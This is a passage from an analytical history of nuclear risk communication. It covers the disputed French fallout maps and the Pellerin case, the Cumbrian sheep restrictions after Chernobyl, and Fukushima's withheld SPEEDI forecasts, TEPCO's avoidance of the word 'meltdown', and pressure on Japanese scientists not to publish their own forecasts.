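Otway, Haastrup and colleagues (1988), in *Risk Communication in Europe after Chernobyl*, analysed press coverage in seven European countries. They found that journalists had reported official information reasonably well, and that the confusion in their stories mostly reflected confusion among officials and scientists.

In 1986 Michèle Rivasi, a biology teacher, and others founded CRIIRAD, a radiation laboratory independent of the state and the nuclear industry, to take their own measurements. In the memoir *Mon Tchernobyl à moi* (SFRP, 2021), a radiation protection specialist complains that the affair helped to create anti-nuclear associations and launch political careers. Rivasi did later sit in the French and European parliaments, but independent measurements were needed because the state's own institutes could not agree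 on a map of the fallout.

### Five attempts at a map

In February 2002, two ministers asked Aurengo to examine the conflicting maps and report within six months, but he took four years. The table summarises the findings in his report, *Rapport sur les conséquences de l’accident de Tchernobyl en France* (Aurengo, 2006). The IPSN, a research institute attached to the atomic energy commission, merged with the SCPRI's successor in 2002 to form the IRSN.

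| Map | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SCPRI, May and June 1986 | 80 samples of soil and plants | Too few samples, especially in Provence and Corsica, and averages that hid local differences |
| IPSN, 1997 | Radioactivity in many foods | Averages over four broad zones |
| European Commission, 1998 | 35 SCPRI soil measurements | Clear errors in Corsica and Alsace-Lorraine |
| IPSN and IRSN, 2002 and 2003 | Total rainfall and estimated caesium in the air | Up to 3.3 times too high in Corsica |
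| IRSN, 2005 | Daily rainfall and air measurements, some from filters kept since 1986 | More than half the soil measurements came from 1.5 per cent of the country |

Aurengo concluded that no map gave reliable amounts, though all the maps showed more fallout in the east and where it had rained. New soil samples could not easily correct them because caesium-134, which distinguishes Chernobyl fallout from that of old bomb tests, has a half-life of about two years and had nearly disappeared by the late 1990s.

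Aurengo also warned that people expected too much of the maps of caesium in the soil. Rain beyond about 15 millimetres brings more caesium to the soil but doesn't increase the amount in grass and leafy vegetables, or therefore in milk. The maps also can't show how much iodine a child drank in May 1986. This weakens the argument that the later maps exposed a hidden danger to health. But averages can understate some people's exposure, because a family that ate only its own produce in a wet district could have received much more than the typical dose. Aurengo was president of the French radiation protection society and wrote the report alone after his working group had stopped meeting, but his main criticisms were of the official institutes.

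### The case against Pellerin

The criminal inquiry began in 2001, after a complaint by CRIIRAD, individual patients and an association of thyroid patients. In 2006 the investigating judge charged Pellerin with "aggravated deception", relying on a study that pointed to much higher local values, according to *Science* (2006). Pellerin denied any wrongdoing. Marcel Boiteux, a former head of the state electricity company, thought Pellerin had at worst tried to prevent panic. *Science* noted that even if the SCPRI had been too optimistic, any effect on health in France would be hard to establish.

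According to Pratiques' *La santé, une affaire collective*, an account sympathetic to the patients, the judge compared the frequency of thyroid cancer in the most exposed parts of France with that in certain areas of Ukraine and found them similar. This was a weak argument about health, because two places can have similar rates for different reasons, including how often doctors use ultrasound. In March 2011 the Paris appeal court suspended her and heard the case in private, and the prosecution service supported Pellerin.

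The court then ended the inquiry without a trial, and the patients' lawyer said the decision would leave a bitter taste, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le nuage s'évapore en un non-lieu*. Enerzine reports that investigators had been unable to link the cloud to the rise in thyroid cancer, including an apparently abnormal rise in Corsica. Pellerin was finally cleared in November 2012, a few months before he died. The lack of proof that the cloud had caused cancer was a good reason to drop a criminal case, but it left open whether the bulletins had given people enough information. The private hearing can't have persuaded anyone who already suspected concealment. Champion (2021), who had worked on the IRSN's maps, described the idea that the cloud stopped at the border as still firmly established in France.

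### A ban for 21 days

The cloud reached Britain on 2 May 1986, and thunderstorms washed caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, North Wales and Scotland. On 6 May the environment secretary, Kenneth Baker, told the Commons that the effects had already been assessed and that "none presents a risk to health" (Hansard). He also released the monitoring data, starting with about 50 copies at each of three press offices, and said that nothing like it would ever come out of Russia.

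John Dunster, the head of the National Radiological Protection Board, who had described the Windscale milk monitoring in 1958, said that the fallout would kill tens of people in Britain. Wybrew, an official, later pointed out that Baker and Dunster had relied on the same analysis, and that Dunster was estimating deaths from a risk he also thought insignificant. The Sunday Post's *Chernobyl disaster plunged Whitehall into chaos, records show* quotes Wybrew's view that the poorly coordinated advice "aroused rather than calmed public anxiety".

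According to Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb on 13 May, a week after Baker's statement. The limit was 1,000. The minister, Michael Jopling, later said that he had heard of a lamb over the limit on 22 May and that his department had published the reading on 30 May (Hansard). He did not ban the movement and slaughter of sheep until 20 June because, he explained, the first high readings came only from young lambs that were not due for sale until the autumn (Hansard). The ministry had delayed acting on the reading but had not hidden it.

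Jopling set the ban at 21 days and told the Commons that he expected levels to fall (Hansard). His scientists were confident because they wrongly assumed that the lambs would be eating clean grass. A lamb gets rid of half its caesium about every 12 days, so one that starts at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram and eats clean grass drops below the limit in a week, and to about 450 in three weeks. Researchers had studied lowland clay soils, where caesium binds to the clay and roots cannot take it up. In the acid, peaty soil of the fells, caesium stays mobile, so it passed into new grass and from there back into the lambs.

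On the day of the ban, the opposition spokesman, Brynmor John, told the Commons he understood that the contamination might continue for many years. Ecologists later told researchers that they had also warned the government, but that physicists dominated its advice. On 3 July, Jopling reported an "encouraging reduction" in parts of Cumbria and extended the ban elsewhere for three weeks (Hansard). On 24 July, the government extended it again, with no end date.

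The controls initially covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep. *Post-Chernobyl surveys of radiocaesium in soil, vegetation, wildlife and fungi* (Chaplow, Beresford and Barnett, 2015) reports that the last of them, on 334 farms in Wales and 8 in Cumbria, ended in June 2012. By then officials no longer treated 1,000 becquerels per kilogram as the line between safe and unsafe lamb. The Food Standards Agency instead calculated the dose to people who ate a lot of lamb from the restricted hills, and found that it would be at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with an international reference level of 1 millisievert.

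### What the farmers knew about sheep

Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) gives the best account of the farmers' side. Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, and two interviewers, Peter and Jean Williams, recorded more than 50 conversations with farmers, farmers' wives, officials, scientists and others, each lasting one to two hours. They visited some people several times and also attended markets and public meetings.

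Officials had advised farmers to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley pastures until the animals' caesium levels fell. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Keeping too many lambs would also weaken the ewes and reduce the next year's lamb crop. Some farmers who followed the advice lost compensation because they had not sold within the required period. Others sold lambs marked as contaminated at very low prices to lowland farmers, who resold them at a profit once the caesium had cleared.

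Government scientists also tested whether bentonite, a clay mineral, would keep caesium out of the grass, and fenced sheep into plots on the fells to compare treatments. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind fences. Wynne says that the scientists ignored the warning and later quietly dropped the trials for that reason. According to a published paper on the tests, the sheep did lose weight, but the bentonite may have been to blame. The farmers may well have been right about the fences, but their case is much clearer on the valley grass.

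The farmers also saw how scientists produced the official figures. To check a live sheep, a monitor had to hold a detector against its backside while it jumped about. One farmer recalled that 13 or 14 animals had failed, and that the monitor had retested them and "got them down to three". Repeating a noisy measurement is good practice, but a farmer who had heard officials speak with complete certainty had reason to question the results.

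### Whose caesium was it?

The most contaminated land in Cumbria formed a crescent close to Sellafield, the site of the 1957 Windscale fire. Many farmers privately suspected that the caesium had been there for years and that Chernobyl was a convenient excuse. When the interviewers asked why they doubted the official explanation, many talked about the secrecy after the fire. Wynne eventually realised that these farmers distrusted the new claim because of how officials had treated them over the fire.

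Scientists tested the suspicion by measuring the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137. Fresh Chernobyl fallout contained about one becquerel of caesium-134 for every two of caesium-137. In fallout from the 1957 fire or the bomb tests, almost all the caesium-134 had decayed by 1986. Jopling told the Commons on 20 June that the ratio in the lambs was characteristic of Chernobyl and not of "anything to do with Sellafield".

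He seems to have been right about the lambs, which had been eating grass with fresh fallout on it, but the soil also contained older caesium. Beresford, Howard and colleagues (1992), in *The uptake by vegetation of Chernobyl and aged radiocaesium*, took the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 in Chernobyl fallout as 0.53. If old fallout contains no caesium-134, the share of caesium-137 from Chernobyl is the measured ratio, corrected for decay, divided by 0.53. A ratio of 0.22, for example, would mean that about 42 per cent came from Chernobyl. At two sites in the restricted area, Beresford and colleagues found that older caesium made up 59 and 44 per cent of the total. Chaplow and colleagues report a range of 30 to 60 per cent for the three areas surveyed in 1989 and 1990.

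Much of the caesium had been there before Chernobyl, as the farmers believed, but they were wrong that none of it had come from Russia. The ratio cannot show how much of the older caesium came from the fire and how much from bomb tests, because neither source had any caesium-134 left. In 1989 the ministry said that the fire had significantly increased radioactivity in Cumbrian soil, but that Britain's other nuclear activities had added a negligible amount (Hansard). By then plants were taking up old and new caesium from the top four centimetres of soil about equally, although more of the old caesium had sunk too deep for them to reach.

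Farmers asked the ministry for pre-1986 measurements from the fells, which could have shown whether their sheep were already contaminated before Chernobyl. The ministry had readings only from the coast. Nobody appears to have monitored the high fells after the 1957 fire, although doing so might have shown that caesium in peat stays available to plants. Some farmers thought the ministry was hiding the data, and others thought it had deliberately avoided collecting any. The simpler explanation is that officials after the fire were worried about iodine in milk and did not think about caesium in sheep.

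### Secrecy, certainty and failed predictions

British officials restricted some information. *The Guardian* published the first national map of the fallout, by the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, on 25 July 1986. Wynne reports that someone had pressed the director of the institute's Cumbrian laboratory not to publish it. In February 1987, ministry officials refused to let an American television crew film a meeting with farmers. In November 1988, the ministry showed the farmers' union a preliminary map from an aerial survey but would not give it to Parliament, promising the full report later (Hansard). Withholding the map from Parliament is defensible because the figures were unfinished, though the ministry had already shown it to the union.

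The older secrecy over Windscale mattered more to Cumbrian farmers' distrust than secrecy about Chernobyl, because it gave them a reason to interpret honest mistakes as lies. Secrecy about Chernobyl cannot have been the main cause, since the British government published raw data on caesium in rainwater on 15 May, before the ban on moving and slaughtering sheep, and farmers could see from their own sheep that the official predictions had failed.

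The comparison between two groups of scientists suggests that false certainty did more damage than admitting uncertainty would have. Farmers came to trust the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology's local staff, who spoke plainly and admitted what they did not know, while the ministry's reputation worsened. The institute's scientists also lived nearby and understood hill farming, so their candour may not have been the only reason. Even so, the farmers clearly did not need certainty to trust someone. A union representative told Wynne's team that "when a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

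In Cumbria, the failed prediction cost people money, and they knew which week it had failed. In France, distrust lasted for decades even though nobody has shown that Pellerin's judgement about health was wrong. The Agriculture Ministry's false statement discredited accurate ones as well, because few people distinguished one official body from another. Officials can therefore lose the public's trust without a failed prediction, though in Cumbria the failed prediction probably did more than anything else to turn private doubts into open anger.

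Interviews alone cannot measure how much each cause contributed. Wynne reports what "many" or "most" farmers thought but gives no counts. His team interviewed them after the predictions had failed, when they were losing money and the 1957 fire was back in the news, so their memories of the fire may have become more bitter. At the time, they had shown little open hostility, and most stayed out of the 1977 public inquiry into Sellafield's expansion. Wynne thinks they already distrusted the plant but kept quiet because relatives and neighbours worked there. His explanation is plausible, but nobody interviewed the farmers in 1977 to check it.

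Wynne's broader theory, that people judge science by how it treats their social identity, is harder to test. Some farmers believed the scientists had known all along that the caesium would stay, while others thought they were too arrogant to admit ignorance. Wynne recognises that these beliefs conflict but takes both as signs of a threatened identity, so it is hard to imagine an answer that would have counted against his theory. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review of a book that included the study, called the results of such interviews "hardly surprising". The sociologist Harry Collins and his colleague Robert Evans re-examined the case because they worried that scholars were erasing the boundary between experts and the public. The farmers were experts on sheep, so the study is better evidence for consulting people with relevant experience than for letting everyone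 decide technical questions.

Nisbet describes how relations improved once farmers helped with the monitoring and could discuss the results, although the farmers never regained much trust in central government. Some younger farmers came to value the tests because the testing reassured customers. When the Food Standards Agency proposed ending the controls in 2011, a few Welsh farmers worried that shoppers would misunderstand the new explanation of the risk and stop buying their lamb. The agency ended the controls and received no complaints from consumers.

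## Fukushima, 2011: unpublished fallout forecasts and the avoided word "meltdown"

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's north-east coast, and three reactors lost their cooling. Japan's government was better equipped than the French and British officials who had to judge Chernobyl's fallout in 1986 before anyone could map it. It had SPEEDI, a computer system that forecasts where the wind will carry a radioactive release. SPEEDI ran from the first afternoon, but the government published none of its results for twelve days and most of them only after seven weeks. TEPCO, the plant's operator, avoided the word "meltdown" for two months.

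### Who had the maps

*Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* gives the fullest account of what happened to the forecasts. It is part of the interim report of ICANPS, a government-appointed investigation committee. SPEEDI normally works from an estimate of the release, which a second system calculates from instruments in the plant. The connection to the plant failed on 11 March. ICANPS added in its final report that a relay at the plant had no backup battery, because TEPCO had found the cable too short in November 2010 and never finished the job. But the battery would have lasted only about two hours, and the government's own data line also broke down on the afternoon of 11 March.

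At 16:49 the operators switched to a fallback, making hourly maps that assumed the plant was releasing one becquerel an hour. These could show where the radioactive material would spread, but not how much there would be. The operators sent the maps to the science ministry, to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the plant, and to the Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government. A monitoring centre in Fukushima used one to plan its first measurements. According to ICANPS, the other recipients thought maps without real doses had no practical use, and did not think of publishing any.

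Fukushima Prefecture received the maps by e-mail starting on the night of 12 March and deleted most of them. *Fukushima governor apologizes for radiation forecast fiasco* reports the governor's explanation that his staff had overlooked the maps among piles of other documents.

The three national bodies also ran 84 forecasts based on guesses about how much radioactive material was released. NISA received one shortly after 1:30 a.m. on 12 March and faxed it to the prime minister's office with a warning that it was unreliable. Staff there treated it as background information and did not show it to the prime minister, Naoto Kan. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, later said the fax had not reached him either, according to The Japan Times' *Crisis center kept in dark on SPEEDI data*. The hourly maps for that night showed the wind blowing out to sea, so the failure to pass on the fax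 probably did little harm by itself, but it meant that the people choosing the evacuation zones did not know they could ask for more forecasts.

| What officials had | When they had it | When the public got it |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly maps for one becquerel an hour | From 11 March | By 3 May |
| Forecasts with guessed releases | From 12 March | From 3 May, some as late as July |
| Air samples containing tellurium-132 | From 12 March | Mostly 3 June |
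| American aerial survey | 18 to 20 March | About 22 March |
| Estimated thyroid doses to infants | 23 March | 23 March |

Foreign officials sometimes got the maps before the Japanese public did. *21MAR 0031 Speedi Data* (Hinds, 2011), an e-mail released by the American nuclear regulator, shows that the centre running SPEEDI sent its midnight map to a recipient, and that the US Embassy in Tokyo passed on that recipient's copy within hours, when the public had still seen none of the maps.

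### The meeting of 15 March

On 15 March, when reporters asked the science ministry for the forecasts, its leaders looked at a far more frightening calculation. It assumed that the reactors released 1,000 petabecquerels of iodine and ten times as much noble gas all at once. The iodine figure was at least twice UNSCEAR's later estimate of the iodine-131 released during the entire accident. The results showed a highly radioactive cloud crossing Tohoku, the region the tsunami had just devastated.

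The Japan Times reported on an internal memo of 19 March, according to which the minister, Yoshiaki Takaki, and other senior figures decided at this point to withhold the forecasts. The memo said that the prediction "could by no means be released to the public" and that officials should prepare more general data instead. A ministry official replied that nobody had made such a decision and that the memo was inaccurate. ICANPS also found that the meeting reached no firm conclusion. Its interim report had mentioned a view that publication could cause "unnecessary confusion", but the final report withdrew this because others at the meeting effectively denied it.

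The memo is still fairly good evidence, because ministry staff wrote it for their own use within four days, before the forecasts had become a scandal. Kan Suzuki, the vice-minister, said that nobody had assumed a total release and that publishing such an estimate could have caused panic, but the calculation ICANPS describes did assume a total release. There was a reasonable case for withholding this map, or at least for explaining it carefully, since it showed something that had not happened, whereas the hourly maps needed only a sentence of explanation.

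The next morning Edano assigned the science ministry to collect radiation readings and the Nuclear Safety Commission to evaluate them. Nobody at the meeting mentioned SPEEDI. Suzuki concluded that the system was now the Commission's responsibility, and the ministry told the Commission so orally and sent over two operators. The Commission thought it had only been given use of the system, so neither body believed that publishing the forecasts was its job. Scientists outside government, meanwhile, were under pressure not to publish their own.

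The Commission then used SPEEDI to work backwards from radiation readings to the size of the release. If the map for a release of one unit predicts 0.002 microsieverts an hour at one spot and a meter there reads 30, the plant must have released about 15,000 units. On the morning of 23 March this method gave thyroid doses above 100 millisieverts for infants in places well outside the evacuation zone. Kan and his advisers decided not to enlarge the zone, because the calculation was for a child who stayed outdoors 24 hours a day. They ordered thyroid checks on children instead and had the Commission publish the map that night. *NSC releases predicted radiation exposure using extreme conditions* names Minamisoma, Iitate and Kawamata, to the north-west, and part of Iwaki, to the south. The checks found no child above the screening level at the end of March.

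By mid-April the three bodies had nearly agreed on a policy for the rest. They would hand over the hourly maps on formal request but withhold the forecasts based on guessed radioactive releases, on the grounds that these would confuse people. On 25 April they asked Edano to approve the policy, but he told them to publish everything.

### Whose explanation fits?

Goshi Hosono, the minister in charge of the crisis, gave two reasons for the delay. Charles Digges of Bellona (2011) reports that Hosono called the early forecasts incomplete and inaccurate, and said he first saw any on 23 March, the day the government published them. The New York Times article *Anger in Japan Over Withheld Radiation Forecasts* reports that he said officials had withheld some information, including SPEEDI data, for fear of "creating a panic". Different officials may have had different reasons, but one who thought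 the forecasts worthless would have had little reason to fear that they would cause panic.

Toshiso Kosako, a University of Tokyo professor who became a cabinet adviser on 16 March, made the most serious accusation. According to the same report, he said the prime minister's office knew about SPEEDI and still refused to release the results, because officials did not want to answer for costly evacuations if the estimates later proved doubtful. His account does not fit the events of 23 March very well, since he attended the discussion that day and the prime minister's office ordered publication within hours. It fits the following month better, when ministries were consulting Edano's deputy about disclosure and the other maps remained unpublished. But the claim about the motive rests on Kosako's word, and the officials dispute it.

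Edano's account has more support. On 5 April he told the Meteorological Agency to publish its own forecasts, and on 25 April he overruled the ministries. Kan told parliament that he had known nothing about SPEEDI, although he had led a nuclear drill that used it the year before.

In July 2012 the science ministry accepted part of the blame. The Asahi Shimbun's *Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data* reports the ministry's view that it had followed the disaster plan by running forecasts and notifying other agencies, but should have considered briefing them on the results. The plan did not cover forecasts made without real release figures. This gap explains the first days fairly well, and the evidence up to 14 March points to a failure to pass data on. From 15 March the ministry was probably restricting at least the worst-case forecast on purpose, and by April officials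 had a written rule in mind for what to refuse.

### What one unit can tell you

Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, dismissed the hourly maps as "a mere weather report". He was partly right, because the maps contained no information about the reactors, but people choosing a road out of town mostly need to know the weather.

A small amount of radioactive material does not change the wind that carries it, so releasing ten times as much of the same substance from the same height makes the concentration ten times higher everywhere downwind. A forecast that assumes the plant releases one unit of material can therefore correctly predict which of two towns will have the higher concentration, even when nobody knows how much is escaping.

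Suppose the wind blows south for an hour and then north-west for an hour. The figures below are concentrations added up over the two hours, in arbitrary units.

| Release | North-western town | Southern town |
|---|---|---|
| One unit in the first hour only | 0 | 5 |
| One unit in the second hour only | 8 | 0 |
| One unit in each hour | 8 | 5 |
| A million units in each hour | 8 million | 5 million |
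| Ten units in the first hour, one in the second | 8 | 50 |

If the release is steady, making it a million times larger leaves the north-western town worse off by the same proportion. But if most of the material escapes in the first hour, the southern town gets six times as much as the north-western one. Each town's total is the sum, over all the hours, of the amount released in that hour multiplied by the town's figure for one unit released in that hour. A planner who doesn't know the timing can be sure of the ranking only if one town's figure is at least as high as the other's in every hour.

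On 15 March, radiation at the plant's main gate reached 11,930 microsieverts an hour at 9 a.m., when the wind was forecast to blow south-west, and about 8,000 late that evening, when it was forecast to blow north-west. A map of the morning's fallout would therefore have been a poor guide to where fallout went that night. Forecasts can also get the timing of a wind change wrong. If the wind turns two hours later than predicted, the map will show a release during those two hours reaching the wrong town.

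Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* compares the forecasts with readings that the prefecture recovered from its monitoring posts and published in September 2012. SPEEDI predicted the plumes' movement to within two or three hours on the afternoon of 12 March and through 15 and 16 March. It failed on the mornings of 12 and 13 March, when there was almost no wind and small amounts of material drifted in several directions. Chino works for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which helped calculate releases with SPEEDI, so he had some interest in a good result. But he compared published forecasts with published readings and reported the failures too.

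He also found that forecasts covering a whole day were more accurate than hourly ones, because timing errors partly cancel out. NISA received one of the whole-day forecasts at 6:51 a.m. on 15 March, after workers heard what sounded like an explosion at the second reactor. It showed contamination building up to the north-west, where the heaviest fallout came down that evening.

### Would publication have spared anyone?

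The SPEEDI forecasts would have made little difference to the first evacuation orders. The government ordered everyone within 3 kilometres of the plant to leave on the evening of 11 March, then everyone within 10 kilometres at dawn the next day and within 20 that evening. The wind was forecast to blow mainly out to sea during the first two orders and for most of the night after the third. ICANPS's *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date* concluded that officials would presumably have chosen the same zones even if someone had mentioned SPEEDI.

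At 13:42 on 12 March, NISA received a forecast for the planned venting of the first reactor, which showed the plume heading towards Kamihatori, 5.6 kilometres north-west of the plant. By 3 p.m. a monitoring post there was recording 1,590 microsieverts an hour. Digges, relying on the Associated Press, reports that about 400 people were at Karino Elementary School in Namie, an evacuation shelter some 10 kilometres from the plant, even though SPEEDI had placed it in the plume's path. When the mayor realised from television that they were in danger, he sent buses, which took some of them to another part of town that was also on the forecast path.

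Many people from Namie went to the district of Tsushima. The wind carried most of the releases out to sea on 13 March and until the evening of the 14th, although an article reposted by Desdemona Despair says the winds had been blowing directly towards Tsushima. The worst day was the 15th. Namie's mayor had already decided that morning to move everyone further west to Nihonmatsu, and Minamisoma was helping residents leave for Iitate and Kawamata. ICANPS found that people who set out at around 3 p.m. had probably travelled in the same direction as the plume.

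The forecast of 6:51 could have given them eight hours' warning. A family that saw it could have left before noon, gone another way, or stayed indoors with the windows shut until the next day. Officials did use the forecasts that day to send a monitoring team north-west. That evening the team measured 330 microsieverts an hour in Namie. At that rate, three hours outdoors would have given a person about 1 millisievert, the usual annual limit. The ministry published the reading on 16 March but gave the wrong place name, which it corrected eleven months later.

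The dose people would have avoided is uncertain. Infants' reconstructed thyroid doses varied with the evacuation route, so the choice of route could change the dose by several millisieverts or more. For most children the benefit would have been small, but publishing the maps would have taken almost no effort. Towns mostly learned of the evacuation orders from television, and a weather presenter could have shown the plume map in the same bulletin.

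The official inquiries disagreed about how useful the forecasts would have been for evacuation. ICANPS thought they could have helped towns and residents choose when and where to go, and according to Chino, an independent commission and the government's own report to the IAEA also thought officials should have used them. But the commission appointed by parliament considered them of limited use for deciding evacuations and wanted better emergency monitoring instead. At a European meeting on nuclear emergencies, recorded by NERIS (2012), the Japanese specialist Homma compared caesium maps calculated from models of the damaged reactors with an aerial survey. He took the difference as a sign of how hard it is to recommend protective action from computed doses.

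Much of this disagreement is about two uses of a forecast, deciding who should evacuate and choosing which route they should take. Japan's emergency drills had used SPEEDI to calculate doses and order people out wherever the dose passed a set level. That calculation requires knowing the actual release, so Homma's objection is a strong one, and it is safer to evacuate a circle around the plant based on conditions inside it. Choosing a route requires only a wind forecast for the next few hours. Some of the maps would have been wrong, and a family might have left a safe place because of one. That is the best argument against publishing them for this purpose, but printing the likely error on each map would have reduced the risk, and the towns were already sending people away with no information about the wind.

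### An American map and a pile of faxes

Aerial measurements would have shown where the fallout lay, and Japan nearly began making them on 12 March. That day a military helicopter landed at a sports park in Aomori, in the far north, to pick up a radiation survey team. The crew found nobody there and left after ten minutes. The survey team arrived later, by 2:30 that afternoon. The first Japanese survey flight took place on 25 March. A flight on 12 March would have been too early to detect the contamination that fell on 15 March, but a team already flying surveys could have found it.

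The US Department of Energy flew its own survey from 17 to 20 March. Japan's foreign ministry passed the maps to NISA on 18 and 20 March, and to the science ministry on 20 March. ICANPS could not establish who at NISA had seen them, partly because the people involved remembered so little. The science ministry saw that the maps matched its own readings, and the next day it noticed that the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was supposed to evaluate such data, had not received them. The ministry also asked the Americans, who had reportedly wanted the maps kept private, for permission to publish. The Americans released the maps themselves on about 22 March. The science ministry had helped to end a delay of a few days for the public. NISA's failure was more serious because it had measurements while the government was still arguing over whether forecasts were reliable.

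The tellurium-132 finding took much longer to become public. A team collected airborne dust in Namie at about 8:40 a.m. on 12 March, hours before the first reactor building exploded, and found that it contained tellurium-132, iodine and caesium. Digges writes that experts call tellurium-132 telltale evidence of a meltdown. NISA published the result on 3 June. By then the tellurium, which has a half-life of about three days, had decayed away, so nobody could confirm the finding with new samples.

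Officials explained that they had left the files behind when they abandoned their emergency centre near the plant, and had only just retrieved them. ICANPS found this explanation incomplete, because the centre had already sent the results to Tokyo in March. Staff in Tokyo had published only the readings that arrived in neat tables. This looks more like carelessness than concealment, especially since NISA had published another tellurium reading on 14 March, in a bulletin about earthquake damage, which an official trying to hide a meltdown would be unlikely to do. But the misleading explanation in June gave people good reason to suspect something worse than carelessness.

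### "It looks like a core meltdown is occurring"

At about 2 p.m. on 12 March, NISA's spokesman, Koichiro Nakamura, told reporters that a core meltdown was possible and seemed to be happening. The water in the first reactor had been below the top of the fuel for hours, and instruments had detected caesium nearby. Nakamura had cleared the statement with his director-general, who agreed that they had to say so if the facts supported it.

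The director-general then learned that the prime minister's office was worried about the announcement. He told his staff to get the office's approval before each press conference and sent word to Nakamura to be careful about what he said. Nakamura gave one more briefing and asked to be replaced. Over the next day three other officials took over in turn. One of them still said nobody could rule out a meltdown, but the agency stopped using the term itself and said the condition of the core was unclear.

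TEPCO's vice-president, Sakae Muto, spoke of a "possibility of meltdown" until 14 March, according to *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of 'meltdown'*. The company's president, Masataka Shimizu, then told him not to use the word. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a public relations official delivered the instruction during a press conference. From then on TEPCO spoke of "core damage" and did not say until May that fuel had melted and fallen to the bottom of a reactor.

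TEPCO's manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 per cent of the fuel. On 15 March the company published damage estimates of 70, 30 and 25 per cent for the three reactors. All three had melted down by that definition, but few outsiders had the manual they needed to see this.

The condition of the fuel was somewhat uncertain. Fuel damage can mean only that the metal tubes around the fuel have burst, whereas under definitions that NISA drew up in April, a "meltdown" required molten fuel to have fallen to the lower part of the core. No instrument showed in March that this had happened. That uncertainty would have justified explaining the term, or calling a meltdown likely, as Nakamura had done, but not an order to avoid the word.

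In 2016 TEPCO admitted that its staff could have declared a meltdown within three days by following the manual, and three lawyers it had hired investigated why they did not. The Japan Times (2016) reports that the lawyers concluded the government had very probably put pressure on Shimizu. The evidence is thin. Daily Herald reports that the lawyers found no proof of this, and *Tepco head apologizes for 3/11 ban issued on 'meltdown'*, an article reposted by Fairewinds, says that they did not interview Kan or Edano because they had no authority to. South China Morning Post's *Former Japanese official denies pressuring power company not to use the word* reports that Edano denied that he or Kan had ever made such a request. He also threatened to sue.

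ICANPS had already documented something similar. On 13 March the prime minister's office warned Shimizu about a photograph of the wrecked first reactor building, which a TEPCO manager in Fukushima had shown at an open meeting without telling Tokyo. Shimizu then ordered his staff to clear announcements with the office. The next morning, pressure in the third reactor's containment rose above its design limit, and NISA told TEPCO not to announce this before the government did. NISA announced it at 9:15, more than an hour after the plant's manager had formally reported it, and the reactor building exploded at 11:01. Having just been reprimanded over the photograph, Shimizu might well have banned the word "meltdown" without being asked.

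TEPCO (2016) apologised for its former leaders. Its president at the time, Naomi Hirose, told reporters, "I would say it was a cover-up." The lawyers found that the company had broken no law.

### What it did to trust

ICANPS thought that slow announcements and vague wording had made the public suspect that the government was withholding facts. It singled out the repeated assurance that radiation would have no "immediate" effect on health. Some people took this to mean they had nothing to worry about, and others that they would fall ill later. Officials had chosen the phrase because cancers take years to appear and the effects of low doses are uncertain, but they seldom explained this.

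Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Communication in the Fukushima Crisis* describes how suspicion of the authorities became pervasive in those days. Terashima, a Japanese broadcaster whose station had shown the first explosion, said many viewers left home once they saw how serious it was, and called fear of panic an irresponsible excuse for withholding such information. People who could not find footage of the explosions on Japanese channels watched foreign news clips on YouTube.

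These accounts show that people had reasons for distrust, but not how many people lost trust or how much of that loss was due to the unpublished forecasts. The accident would have damaged faith in nuclear experts even if every map had come out on time. Katsutaka Idogawa, the mayor of Futaba, next to the plant, recalled that TEPCO and NISA had always assured him there would never be an accident. The accident on 11 March was enough reason for him to stop believing them, whether or not he knew about SPEEDI.

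A ten-year review from International House of Japan (2026) describes a "trilemma" in which officials have to limit radiation exposure, public anxiety and economic damage at the same time. Early on 15 March, limiting exposure meant telling people north-west of the plant about the wind, even if it frightened them. Hidenori Arakawa, principal of Karino Elementary School, learned about the forecast only afterwards. "When I think about it now, I am outraged," he said. "Our lives were put at risk."

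## Fukushima: pressure on scientists and control of research data

While Japan's ministries were failing to publish the SPEEDI forecasts, the president of the Meteorological Society of Japan asked its members to be careful about releasing their own forecasts. At the end of the same month, officials stopped funding the country's longest-running measurements of fallout. In later disputes over residents' doses and children's thyroids, scientists themselves often controlled the data.

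### A request to 'bear in mind'

On 15 March 2011 the wind carried radioactive material towards Tokyo. By early the next morning, meteorologists were arguing on a private mailing list about whether to do anything. According to minutes of the Meteorological Society's December 2011 council meeting, some were frustrated at doing nothing, but more thought that a responsible agency should give a single, consistent message. That afternoon, several researchers began sharing simulations that assumed a constant release. Hiroshi Niino, a University of Tokyo professor and the Society's president, told them they could do this as research but should keep the results secure.

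He then sent all the members a letter, dated 18 March, saying that nobody could easily make a reliable forecast without accurate information about the release (Niino, 2011). Members could confuse the government's disaster information, he wrote, if they gave out uncertain results or exchanged them in ways that might carelessly let them reach the public. He said that the science ministry and others had a reliable forecasting system, and that the public would get appropriate information based on it. Disaster prevention was based on providing "single reliable information" and acting on it, he wrote, and he asked members to bear this in mind and respond appropriately.

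The letter did not forbid anyone to publish, and the Society had no power to punish those who did, but a young researcher would almost certainly have understood what the president wanted. Niino later said that members' forecasts might have made ordinary people panic, according to *Weather chief draws flak over plea not to release radiation forecasts*, a news report reprinted by WeatherWatch. Toshio Yamagata, another professor at the same university, replied that the Society had "degenerated into a bureaucratic entity" and that scientists had a duty in a crisis to publish their forecasts and so push the government towards the right course.

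In April, Niino apologised for not explaining himself well. In his follow-up message to members (2011), he said that the single-source rule applied only to disaster information in a critical situation, should never restrict research, and no longer applied now that the releases had continued for so long.

### Were the forecasts good enough?

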